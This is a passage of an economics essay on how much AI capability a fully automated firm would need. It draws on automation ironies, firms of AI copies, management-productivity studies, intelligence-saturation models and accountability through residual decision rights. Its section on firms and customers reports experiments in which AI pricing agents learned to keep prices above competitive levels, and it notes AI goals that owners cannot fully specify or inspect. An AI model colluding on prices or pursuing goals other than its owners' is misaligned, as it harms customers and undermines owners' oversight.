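Metacritic Capital answers this well, arguing that knowledge may be unwritten only because nobody has had time to write it down, and that AI agents that sit in on meetings and read every message have plenty of time. Miessler imagines a manager who is about to dismiss a coordinator called Chris and asks an AI agent to read 13 years of Chris's emails, documents, chat messages and meeting transcripts and work out what Chris did. Within 37 minutes, the agent has scheduled all of Chris's regular tasks, along with 37 others that Chris never got good at.

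The story is invented, but the idea behind it has some support. Li and Zhao report recent work in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from the behaviour of experts and passed it on. A company that has used email for decades has an enormous record of such behaviour.

Chris's emails would show what Chris did, but often not why. If Chris never booked meetings for two directors on the same morning, the agent might copy the habit without learning that they had fallen out, and keep them apart long after they had made up. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, identify this as a general obstacle. Companies write documents for people, who can usually ask about the reasons, but an AI system that reads only the documents cannot trace why anyone made a decision. Marx and colleagues call for research into recovering those reasons from old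 records and from conversations with staff.

The natural solution is to ask staff, but this works only if they answer honestly. Li and Zhao point out that a permanent record of failures with names attached gives employees a reason to keep quiet. Employees who expect the record to lead to their dismissal have an even stronger reason. A firm would do best to collect this knowledge while it still has staff, but that is also when they have the most to lose by sharing it.

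It is also hard to know when the record is complete. Li and Zhao offer a way to estimate this. If each new case has a probability *p* of revealing a relevant fact that the firm's rules have so far ignored, the chance that *T* cases in a row reveal nothing new is (1 − *p*)^*T*. After *T* cases with nothing new, the firm can be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3/*T*, which is 0.3% for a thousand cases.

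Even so, a large firm with 100,000 requests a day could meet 300 new complications daily. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, that the kinds of cases don't change, and that people report failures. If staff stop reporting failures, the rules will appear complete because the firm no longer hears about their faults.

Suppose the agents do record nearly everything. Simple software can apply some of it as rules, such as a warning about the overcharging hotel. The rest will be more like the instruction to find out whether a customer wants sympathy or a figure. Whoever follows that written procedure still has to understand the customer. Recording it reduces the design-time intelligence the firm needs, but every call still requires a modest amount of run-time intelligence. A small model might be enough, since even cheap language models can follow an ordinary conversation. If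 so, the firm would still be using broad capability all day, and Metacritic Capital would be right only that this capability was cheap.

### An overseer without practice

Metacritic Capital's superintelligence would step in only when procedures failed, a role engineers have long given to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating an industrial process can increase the problems with human operators that it was meant to solve. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist who studied process control, the running of plants such as chemical works.

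Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted on the flying site Inner Airmanship (2018), writes that the operator can be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little help in doing them. Automating the easy parts of a job also removes the practice that prepares people for the hard parts. An operator who spends months monitoring an automated plant loses skill, then has to take over when something goes wrong. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time, which may not be available in an emergency.

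Much of this does not apply to an AI overseer. A model with fixed parameters doesn't get rusty or bored. It can read the history of a case in seconds, although the history will help less if nobody recorded the reasons for earlier decisions. The cases it receives may not be especially hard either. The designers Bainbridge described left people the tasks they could not automate, whereas a superintelligence that can write software with almost no effort would mostly leave itself the cases too rare to be worth writing a procedure for. A rare case, such as a stranded harp, need not be difficult, so the overseer would need breadth more often than depth.

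The loss of contact with ordinary work does carry over to a model. An overseer that sees only the requests that software could not settle will overestimate how many of the airline's customers are harpists or fraudsters. Without normal requests for comparison, it will find it harder to tell whether a strange one is suspicious. Unlike a human operator, whose skill fades while the plant stays much the same, the model keeps its skill, but its knowledge goes out of date as the airline changes its fares, aircraft and routes.

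If the superintelligence wrote the procedures and also reviewed the cases in which they failed, the same false belief about customers could affect both tasks. Human designers and supervisors can share a mistake too, but this is less likely when they are different people with different experience.

Marx and colleagues propose that companies should occasionally hand tasks back to people even when machines could do them, so that people keep the skill to step in. An automated airline could do the equivalent by sending a random sample of ordinary requests to its overseer, provided the overseer can retain what it learns from them. The superintelligent overseer would then read routine refund requests every day, but the added cost would be small. At an invented price of 50 cents for a capable model to read a request, checking one request in a hundred would add half a cent to the average cost per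 request.

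## The case that intelligence would change what a firm can do

Firms attempt only what they can afford to do with human staff, so their current work may be the wrong place to start when asking how much intelligence an automated firm would need. Metacritic Capital and Erdil and Barnett both start there, though they disagree about which machines should do the work. An airline doesn't phone every large party before changing their aircraft, because the calls would cost more than the bookings they saved. If such checks cost a few cents, the airline could ask the youth orchestra about its cellos when it booked and choose the aircraft to suit. Nobody would list this among an airline's needs, because airlines have always managed without it.

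### A firm made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay he developed with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a firm that takes full advantage of cheap intelligence. It assumes that AI systems can do basically anything a person can and that they hold every job in the firm. Most of the firm's advantages would then come from its staff being software.

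A fully automated firm could copy its best workers. Firms now struggle to hire and train good people, but an automated firm could run a million copies of an AI engineer, each with the same skills, judgement and tacit knowledge. Copying would also make training cheaper per worker. If teaching a system everything known about faults in aircraft engines cost a hypothetical $10 million, and an airline ran 10,000 copies, the training would cost $1,000 per copy. The firm could also copy whole teams that work well together.

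Patel expects copying to change management even more. In his example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and answer every customer's message. At an airline run this way, the orchestra's first email would reach an AI with the chief executive's judgement and authority, so nobody would need to pass it up the hierarchy.

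The copies would also merge what they learn. A human chief executive learns about a company from filtered reports, whereas a central model could absorb information from every copy, either through summaries or through direct changes to its parameters. This is the least certain part of the case, because the AI agents of 2026 still learn unreliably from their own work, let alone from that of a million copies.

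Once a firm pays only for the computation a job uses, it can decide how much thought to give each job. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computation for its top decision-maker, which could simulate, for example, how regulators would respond if Google bought eBay. That sum is about five times JPMorganChase's planned technology budget for 2026.

Whether such spending makes sense depends on how much it improves decisions. Suppose an airline is about to order $20 billion of aircraft. If more analysis would make the order 1% more valuable, the airline should be willing to pay up to $200 million for it. But no amount of computation will reveal the price of fuel in ten years, and once the analysis has covered everything knowable, further spending will improve the decision very little. Patel was sure only that the right amount for Google was more than $1 billion.

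Finally, a successful automated firm could copy itself. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who concluded that outstanding companies can't clone themselves and take over every market because they are made of people. An automated airline could start a second airline with the same know-how and habits, then a hundred more with small variations, and keep the ones that did best. Patel considers this the most profound difference between automated firms and human ones.

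He gave only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also wrote that their advantages have "nothing to do with raw IQ". This is closer to Metacritic Capital's position than it first appears, because neither thinks a firm would prosper mainly by employing a machine much cleverer than any person.

Metacritic Capital and Patel differ over how much ordinary intelligence the firm would use. Metacritic Capital would leave nearly every request to software, while Patel would have an AI with a good manager's judgement handle each one, and the firm would spend billions more on thinking at the top. Metacritic Capital could reply that software already has many of the advantages Patel describes. When the analyst adds a line about cellos to the refund rule, every office gets it at once. Copying people's judgement is a new advantage only where the firm cannot turn that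 judgement into a procedure.

Copies would also all make the same mistake on the same day, a risk that Patel's essay underrates. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn about this and cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share values in 15 minutes. They also give a reason to doubt Patel's claim that the copies would all work purely for the company's benefit. Developers cannot specify an AI system's goals completely, just as lawyers cannot write a contract that covers everything.

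Patel accepts that a firm of copies would need correction from outside. A company that plans everything internally can become very efficient at making something nobody wants, and it finds this out through its profits and losses. He therefore doubts that a single firm would inevitably take over the whole economy, although he expects firms to become much larger.

### Are large firms already well run?

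Metacritic Capital assumes that the economy is already well organised. If large firms are close to as productive as they can be, a million excellent managers would have little to improve. For about two decades, economists have studied whether firms are that productive, mostly in factories.

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began with the World Management Survey, which scores firms on how they monitor production, set targets and reward staff. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues then adapted it for the US Census Bureau in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019). They asked about 35,000 American factories 16 questions in each of two rounds, covering 2010 and 2015. The questions included how often the factory tracked its performance, from "never" to "hourly or more frequently", and whether it promoted managers for ability or for things like family connections. The law required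 factories to respond, so the sample was much less skewed towards well-run firms than a voluntary one would have been.

They converted the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.62, but 27% of factories scored below 0.5, meaning they used fewer than half of a set of fairly basic practices. A factory that scored 0.1 higher than another produced about 14.5% more per worker. Much of that difference has other causes, because well-managed factories also tend to have more equipment and better-educated staff. The difference was about 2% among factories in the same industry with similar inputs, and less than 1% when the researchers followed the same factories over five years.

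The smallest of these estimates is probably too low, because the scores are rough. The Census Bureau accidentally got answers from two different people at about 500 factories, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.55. Random errors like these make any real relationship look weaker. Bloom and colleagues estimated that management practices account for about 22% of the productivity gap between factories near the top and those near the bottom. That is about as much as research and development and almost twice as much as information technology. They did not claim that better management had caused the difference.

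For a firm like Southwest or J.P. Morgan, the comparison within companies matters more. About 40% of the variation in management was between factories with the same owner. Larger companies had more internal variation, largely because they operate in more places and industries. Bloom and colleagues also cite an older study of 40 units in the food division of a large American corporation, where the best unit was twice as productive as the worst. Not knowing how rivals do things can't explain why a company doesn't copy its own best factory.

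### The Mumbai experiment

Surveys can't show whether good management makes firms productive or productive firms can afford good management. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested whether better management raises productivity. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, describes the design in *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. In 2008 the researchers studied 17 textile firms with 28 plants around Mumbai, and randomly chose 11 of the firms to receive free consulting.

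Many of the plants kept yarn and spare parts without any system, and on average 19% of a plant's workers did nothing but check and mend faulty cloth. Consultants spent about 15 days diagnosing problems at every plant, including those in the comparison group. At the chosen firms, they then spent 15 days a month for four months introducing 38 practices, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording defects by type and reviewing the records daily.

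Defects fell by about half, and productivity rose by 16.6% in the first year. The researchers estimated that each plant made an extra $325,000 a year. The firms had apparently missed these gains because they had never heard of some practices and did not believe others would be profitable. The sample was small, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the American survey. The comparison plants had also received the diagnosis, so the full benefit was larger if the diagnosis helped them too.

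*Do Management Interventions Last?* reports that nine years later the plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but were still ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Common reasons for dropping a practice included a change of manager and directors who were short of time. An automated firm would have neither problem, which supports Patel's point about copying. But keeping a defect log for nine years takes reliability rather than much intelligence.

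We can't apply the 17% to a large American company. The Indian firms were among the largest 1% of the country's manufacturers, but they averaged only about 270 employees, and the 38 practices were already standard in American factories. Southwest, for example, presumably already records its delays.

### Slack in large American firms

Even so, American firms in the same industry differ a great deal in productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* compares factories across 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, a factory more productive than three-quarters of the others produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one more productive than only a quarter.

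The ratio hardly changes, at about 2.55, when the statisticians weight each factory by the hours its staff work, so that large factories dominate. The gap therefore doesn't come mainly from small, struggling workshops. Competition hasn't closed it either, as the ratio on the same basis has risen from about 2.1 in 1987.

Some of this gap has nothing to do with management. A factory with more machines produces more per hour of labour, and when statisticians allow for equipment and materials as well as labour, the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 1.7. They also measure output by its price, so a factory with a fashionable brand looks more efficient, and they use broad industry categories, such as "Beverages", which includes both ice and spirits. The true gap between similar factories must be smaller than the published one, but it would have to be far smaller to support the idea that few improvements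 remain.

Factories are an imperfect guide to airlines and banks, but *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) studied pricing at a large American airline. It found that the airline's fares made sense only as the product of several departments, each supplying part of the information used by a pricing rule, and not as the choices of a single rational decision-maker. According to an earlier version of the paper, the departments coordinated badly, used persistently biased forecasts, and ignored the effect of one fare on demand for another.

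This is a sophisticated firm in a competitive industry, and fares are among an airline's most important decisions. The researchers also found that correcting only one department's errors made little difference, because the other departments' inputs were still wrong. An airline that improved its procedures one at a time could therefore miss most of the gain. Patel's firm, in which one mind staffs every department, would do better, but so would a firm that had a superintelligence redesign the whole pricing system once and then left software to run it.

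The evidence therefore counts against Metacritic Capital's view that few large improvements are left, but less clearly against its view of how much intelligence a firm needs. Most of the measured gap is between firms that use known methods and firms that don't. A firm would have to apply those methods consistently to close the gap, and it could write many of them into procedures. Comparisons among existing firms can't test Patel's more ambitious claim that automated firms would go far beyond today's best.

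### Intelligence saturation

A firm's physical assets limit its output, however well it is run. Suppose an airline's aircraft fly 11 hours a day with 80% of their seats full. If perfect planning raised that to 13 hours with every seat full, the airline would carry about 48% more passengers with the same fleet. Even a planner ten times as intelligent could not then add more passengers, because there would be no empty seats or spare hours left.

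Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn this idea into a model of the whole economy. One of them comes from AI research and the other from economics. They divide production into a physical part, *P*, which includes work that someone has to do in person, and an intelligence part, *I*, which covers everything that people or machines can do remotely. Total output is

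*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on the physical part, and ρ reflects how easily one part can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, the two parts are complements, like aircraft and flight plans, and ρ is negative. In that case, *I*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *I* grows, and output approaches a ceiling that depends only on *P*.

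Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67. The table applies their formula to an economy in which both parts and total output start at 1 and only intelligence grows. It compares a physical weight of 20%, the value in their main simulation, with a weight of 50%.

| Growth in intelligence | Output if physical weight is 20% | Output if physical weight is 50% |
|---|---|---|
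| 10 times | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Without limit | 11.2 | 2.8 |

The returns to intelligence fall quickly. With a weight of 20%, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, while going from 100 times to 1,000 times raises it by only about a fifth. But the ceiling is 11 times the starting output, which would be more than a modest change for an economy. Kording and Marinescu chose the 20% for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual weight, so the table mainly shows how much the result depends on it.

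The ceiling comes from the assumed elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the two parts are substitutes, and output can grow without limit even if physical inputs do not. Kording and Marinescu also try an elasticity of 1.33. With that value and a physical weight of 50%, a thousandfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by about 120 instead of 2.8.

No one has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. They reasoned that capital is more like the physical part and labour more like intelligence. The analogy is loose, since much factory labour is physical and much modern capital is software.

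They also offer indirect evidence of saturation. Information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. These findings fit the model and slow adoption equally well. The chatbot studies also concern tools that wait for a person to ask a question, so they are weak evidence about a firm run by AI agents.

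The model suits some firms better than others. Flying takes aircraft, fuel and crew, so an airline that kept its present fleet would reach its ceiling fairly soon. A bank has fewer physical limits, although it might soon run short of borrowers worth lending to. Unlike the whole economy, a single firm can also get past its ceiling for a while. If clever planning lets one airline earn more from each aircraft, it can lease aircraft from its rivals and keep growing.

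Substitution could also change which firms exist. If greater intelligence led to video meetings good enough to replace business trips, the economy would gain, but Southwest would lose customers.

### Gains to the firm and gains to its customers

The argument so far leaves open who would benefit. In the earlier example, passengers ended up with the $20 that AI saved on each ticket, but competition takes time to lower fares. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, argue that a firm can profit in the short run if it can reorganise around AI more cheaply than its rivals. An airline that carries 100 million passengers a year and gets the saving two years before its rivals would earn an extra $4 billion, even if they could all rent the same model from the start.

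Keeping that lead would be harder. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a rival's AI might uncover the firm's secrets, although Patel expects a firm's own data to give it some protection. For example, General Motors could hire any number of Tesla's engineers, or copies of them, and still lack the millions of hours of driving data used to train Tesla's software.

Such an advantage might grow by itself. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents produce data as they work and the data improve the agents, so the firm with the most work improves fastest. For example, a large bank faces more attempted fraud than a small one, so its agents would get better at spotting it, and customers might move to the safer bank. The leading firm could then keep part of the gain for a long time.

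The companies that supply the AI might also take a large share of the savings. If only a few of them sell frontier models, they could charge the airlines $15 of the $20 that each ticket saves. Competition would then lower fares by only $5, to $195 instead of $180. Chatterji and colleagues warn that concentrated suppliers could squeeze firms this way. The warning is more persuasive because Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out.

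Competition between firms could weaken as well. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent AI pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Customers' own AI agents would make overcharging harder, since they could compare every fare in a second. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

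A better-run firm can also gain at its customers' expense. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated what the airline would charge if it set fares as a single rational decision-maker. Total welfare, which counts the benefit to passengers as well as the airline's profit, was lower than under its existing pricing. In the earlier version of the study, correcting the airline's pricing mistakes and coordinating its fares made them lower for holidaymakers but much higher for business travellers.

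## The case that the remaining human work is about authority

The manager who refunded the youth orchestra had to understand what the orchestra needed and have permission to spend the airline's money. A capable AI system could supply the understanding. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that the permission is harder to automate, because a firm has to give it to someone others can hold accountable.

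In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano replied to Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He assumed for the sake of argument that the technology would improve as fast as Amodei expected. He argued that people would still keep many jobs, because some jobs are expensive to split into separate tasks and organisations need people with the authority to settle conflicts.

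### Weak and strong bundles

A job is a bundle of tasks. When AI can do one of the tasks, the effect on the job depends on how much it costs to separate that task from the rest. Garicano calls a bundle weak if separation is cheap and strong if it is expensive.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and the person's job narrows to the other. Whether employment then falls depends on demand. If AI halves the human work in booking a trip, travel agents will have at least as much work as before only if customers book at least twice as many trips. In a strong bundle, the person still does both tasks, and AI makes them better at the job.

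The Silicon Continent essay lists three things that make a bundle strong. The first is unpredictable demand. A customer may call about a minor bug and turn out to have a much more serious problem with their account, so the firm can't send each task to the right worker in advance. The second is that some tasks improve one another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. The third is that it can be hard to tell who contributed what to joint work, a problem the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz identified. Garicano asks who is legally responsible if AI drafts a report, a person signs it and it proves wrong.

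That last step doesn't necessarily follow, because the law often assigns responsibility without measuring anyone's contribution. For example, an employer is generally liable for mistakes its staff make in the course of their work, even if nobody can tell which employee caused the damage.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI could also change how tasks are bundled into jobs without automating any of them, just by reducing the context people lose when they pass work on. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm weighs the cost of these hand-offs against the higher wage it must pay someone who can do every task in a broad job. If AI lowers the skill a broad job requires, it becomes cheaper to have one person do the whole job.

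### Handing cases over

Garicano's main evidence on hand-offs comes from a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, where Wu spent time. The firm had used a specialised AI model for two years but still needed people to notice what customers didn't say outright and to avoid the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that separating this work from routine questions would take "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and that the coordination would cost too much. The essay supports the claim about cost only with the manager's judgement and gives no figures.

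Yum China, which runs KFC and Pizza Hut restaurants in China, has also separated the two kinds of work on a large scale. Gong, Li and colleagues report that its contact centre divided contacts into requests for information, changes to orders, and complicated or emotional complaints. AI handles the first two kinds from start to finish and sends complaints to experienced staff. By 2025 the AI was processing about 90% of more than 60 million contacts a year. The centre had six times as many contacts as in 2018 and a third as many staff.

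By those figures, people still handled about six million contacts, compared with a total of roughly ten million in 2018. If people had handled nearly all contacts before, the human work fell by less than half. The contacts still left to people were the difficult ones. The case study reports that customer dissatisfaction fell, but it has no comparison group and relies on the company's own figures.

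A rough calculation may explain why the two firms reached different conclusions. Suppose a contact costs $2 if a person handles it and 10 cents if AI does, and each hand-off costs $1 because someone has to catch up on the conversation. If AI takes every contact first and passes on one in ten, the average cost is 40 cents. Splitting the work this way is cheaper than using only people unless almost two-thirds of contacts or more need a person. But if each difficult contact changes hands five times, that threshold falls to a little over a quarter. Yum China can usually recognise a complaint and leave it with one person. In Hangzhou, the delicate moments apparently came up during ordinary conversations.

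Much of this difficulty would disappear in a fully automated firm. One AI model can pass the whole conversation to another in a second, so the customer doesn't have to explain everything again. The Hangzhou manager objects to mixing AI with people, so the objection has little bearing on a firm with no human staff.

Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. Narayanan, a computer scientist, observed in June 2025 that the number of radiologists was growing even though he knew of no identified task at which they beat AI. He suspected that describing a job as a bundle of tasks was incomplete, because few people could fully break their own job into well-defined tasks.

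Yet iKang, a Chinese company that provides health checks, has partly split this bundle. According to HKU CAMO (2026), a research centre at the University of Hong Kong, AI now reads each scan first and a senior radiologist reviews it. The company missed fewer diagnoses and spent less on labour. The radiologists who stayed were generally more experienced, and their basic pay rose. This fits Gans's warning that a strong bundle can protect the top job while eliminating the less expert one below it. Health checks are probably easy to split this way because most patients are well.

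### Travel agents and accountants

Garicano argues that travel agents' work was mostly a weak bundle, while accountants' work is a strong one. Once customers could search for flights and buy tickets online, most no longer needed an agent. Citing the economist Ernie Tedeschi, he reports that employment of American travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* reports a consistent figure, a fall of nearly 50% by 2012.

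The remaining travel agents moved into selling expensive, personalised trips. According to Tedeschi, average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano infers from this that the machines left people the valuable part of the work. But the average would also have risen if the worst-paid agents had left and nobody else had got a pay rise.

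Garicano's discussion of accountants starts from a 2013 estimate that their occupation had a 94% probability of automation. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the source of that figure, estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to computers, but did not forecast how many people would work in them. A decade later, the United States had about 1.6 million accountants and auditors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* puts their median pay at $81,680 in 2024 and projects that their numbers will grow 5% by 2034, compared with 3% for all jobs. The agency expects the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who do more of the routine recording, to fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035.

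Garicano quotes the official figures correctly, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the growth is a projection and other counts are less favourable. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors* shows the workforce falling 11%, from 1.93 million in 2014 to 1.71 million in 2024. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* reports that American public accounting firms added 8.8% more jobs between 2021 and 2025 but only 1.2% more accountants. Accountants have clearly lasted better than travel agents, but it is less clear that their profession is thriving. AI also could not do much accounting for most of the period.

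The accountant's job persists partly because companies listed on American stock exchanges must by law have licensed accountants sign the reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. A better AI accounting model would not change that rule. But one signature can cover the work of hundreds of people, and could equally cover that of hundreds of AI agents.

### Residual decision rights

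No contract or procedure covers everything. Garicano's example is a building contract that requires completion in March but has no rule for when the electrician and the plumber both need the same wall on the same day, so the site manager decides. Garicano calls the authority to decide what contracts and procedures leave open "residual decision rights", a term he takes from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore.

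Large firms have many such conflicts. Marketing wants more advertising, the engineers want more computing power and the lawyers want more checks. They can't all have what they want, so someone has to decide who loses. Garicano argues that this task is institutional rather than cognitive, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be able to take it over.

Garicano thinks the person who decides must meet three requirements. They need knowledge that colleagues and suppliers won't put in writing, because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position. They must also be able to bear consequences, such as being sued, dismissed or publicly blamed. When a product launch at the audio company Sonos failed, for instance, the chief executive lost his job and the company moved on. Finally, other people must accept the decision as legitimate. He regards meetings largely as rituals of fairness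 that help people accept decisions they dislike.

Garicano applies the same reasoning to dealings between firms. xAI could have chosen another site for its Colossus data centre until it had spent billions in Memphis, but after that the city could demand concessions. In a relationship like this, each side wants to deal with someone who will still be around next year and whose reputation will suffer if they break their word. He argues that an AI agent has no reputation to lose and no job to be fired from.

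Full automation would remove many of the conflicts within the firm. An automated airline would have no head of marketing whose career depends on a bigger budget. It would still have to choose between spending on advertising and on new software, but nobody in the firm would feel cheated, so the choice would be closer to a calculation and might require few meetings.

The conflicts with customers, suppliers, lenders and neighbours would remain, but in most of them the firm already bears the consequences. A passenger who is owed a refund sues the airline, not the clerk who refused it. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, lose its reputation and go bankrupt, even though it isn't human. An AI agent acting for the airline could rely on the airline's standing much as the clerk did.

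A corporation can't go to prison, and a fine falls on shareholders who may have known nothing about the wrongdoing. American law therefore also holds some individuals responsible. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company have had to certify its financial reports personally, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Such penalties are meant to make people careful, and they give the public someone to blame. Developers might make an AI system careful by testing and retraining it, but that probably wouldn't satisfy people who had lost their savings.

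### A handful of accountable people

Even if somebody has to be accountable, the firm may not need many such people. J.P. Morgan Chase, which has 320,000 employees, is incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires company directors to be human but allows a board of one. The New York Stock Exchange, where the bank's shares trade, requires at least three directors, to serve on an audit committee. Other laws add to that minimum by requiring people in particular jobs, such as pilots.

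The number of accountable people a firm needs depends mainly on how many decisions they must consider themselves. Suppose a firm receives 100,000 requests a day and one person can properly review 40 of them a day, at 12 minutes each. If one request in a thousand raises a question only a person may settle, the firm needs three reviewers. If one in twenty does, it needs 125, which is still a small staff for a large company. If the law required a person to approve every request, it would need 2,500.

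The firm could save money by making each reviewer approve more. A manager who signs 1,000 loans in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each, which is too little time to form an opinion. The manager would still take the blame and formally hold the residual decision rights, but the AI system that prepared the files would make the decisions. This arrangement might meet the legal requirement for a long time, but it would be less likely to survive a scandal, because people who learned how little the manager had read might stop accepting the signature as legitimate.

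Chief executives of large banks already answer for thousands of decisions they never see. But a court or regulator can question the people in the bank who did see those decisions about their reasons. An automated bank would need an equivalent, such as complete records and an independent way to test why its systems decided as they did.

A handful of people would have more trouble meeting Garicano's requirement for private knowledge, because three directors could not know what every supplier was holding back. An AI agent that negotiated with a supplier every week might learn this, unless the supplier was less willing to confide in a machine that recorded everything. If it did, a director would be accountable without having the agent's knowledge of the supplier.

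### Changes in law and custom

Garicano accepts that AI could acquire legal and social standing of its own. He expects this to happen slowly, because company registers, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to develop and AI has no equivalents. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, also expects slow change. He notes that electricity took about forty years to raise productivity noticeably, because factories had to be redesigned around it, and that the factory system took half a century to displace weavers who worked at home.

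Those delays came largely from rebuilding workplaces, whereas a legislature can change a rule about directors in one session. The law might not have to give AI any legal standing. It could require an automated firm to carry insurance or set money aside, so that anyone it harmed would be compensated without having to show that a person was at fault. Compensation still wouldn't satisfy people who want someone to answer for the decision.

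Whether people expect a human to make a decision seems to depend on the stakes. Few expect a human to approve a card payment or set an air fare, although clerks once did such work. More expect one when someone could lose a home or a job. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of an online loan. Lawmakers added this role for people as machines took over more decisions. They could remove it if customers came to trust the machines more, so today's rules may not be permanent.

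### Jobs and intelligence

Garicano and Amodei disagree about employment, which is a different subject from how much intelligence a firm needs. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* treats the bundle theory as describing the near future, in which strongly bundled jobs stay hard to automate until AI becomes extremely good. In the firm that Metacritic Capital imagined, AI is already that good.

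The two positions are compatible on authority. Three directors could have authority over all the decisions of an airline that ran on simple software and consulted a superintelligence once a week. The firm would not be fully automated in the strict sense, because people would do a little of the management, but it would need no more intelligence than before. Giving the directors the right to decide takes no intelligence. They would need intelligence to decide well, but they could get advice from the same superintelligence.

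The theory of bundles is a bigger problem for Metacritic Capital's argument. If a job's tasks are hard to separate, a firm that wants to automate the job has to automate all of it at once, which takes a system with roughly the breadth of the person it replaces. That supports Erdil and Barnett's picture of broadly capable AI workers running all day, but only where the tasks would still be hard to separate once machines did them. Easy hand-offs between machines should make that less common.

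Serôdio doubts that we can treat an automated firm as an ordinary firm without staff. In his account, firms employ people because nobody can specify all the work in advance. The worker accepts a fixed wage and agrees to take direction, and the employer takes the risk. The firm can't observe a worker's effort or intentions and the worker can't verify the firm's promises, so each has to trust the other, and greater intelligence does not remove this problem.

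Removing the workers would remove their side of the problem, but the owners would still have to trust AI systems whose goals they can't completely specify or inspect. That may be a worse problem, and it would give the owners a reason to pay for capable oversight even if the daily work were simple.

### The pace of organisational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also emphasise institutions, but are mainly concerned with how fast AI will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

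Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles to it seriously. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and with people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The researchers start their analysis from this delay and ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

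Like Metacritic Capital, Kapoor and colleagues predict that a cleverer model will not change an airline overnight, but for a different reason. Metacritic Capital thinks the airline has little use for more intelligence. Kapoor and colleagues think society could gain a great deal from advanced AI but that organisations will take a long time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which spread slowly but eventually changed almost every industry. If an airline had decades to reorganise and regulators cooperated, Metacritic Capital would still expect modest changes, whereas the comparison with electricity suggests large ones.

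Kapoor and colleagues also question how well current AI can do the work firms find hardest to specify. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Much of a manager's work is open-ended too, because nobody can check at the time whether a reorganisation or a new route was the right choice.

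New firms could help distinguish between the two explanations. A new airline has no old departments to reorganise, although it faces the same regulators and passengers. If slow organisational change holds established airlines back, new ones built around capable AI should overtake them. If the new airlines gain no advantage over rivals that use simple software, Metacritic Capital's explanation becomes more plausible.

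## Whether procedures can be written once and run cheaply

In Metacritic Capital's automated firm, a very capable AI does the hard thinking in advance, and cheap systems apply the results to each case. By 2026, engineers at several companies had built small systems of this kind, in which a strong model writes a procedure and ordinary code or a small model runs it.

### Turning warehouse alarms into code

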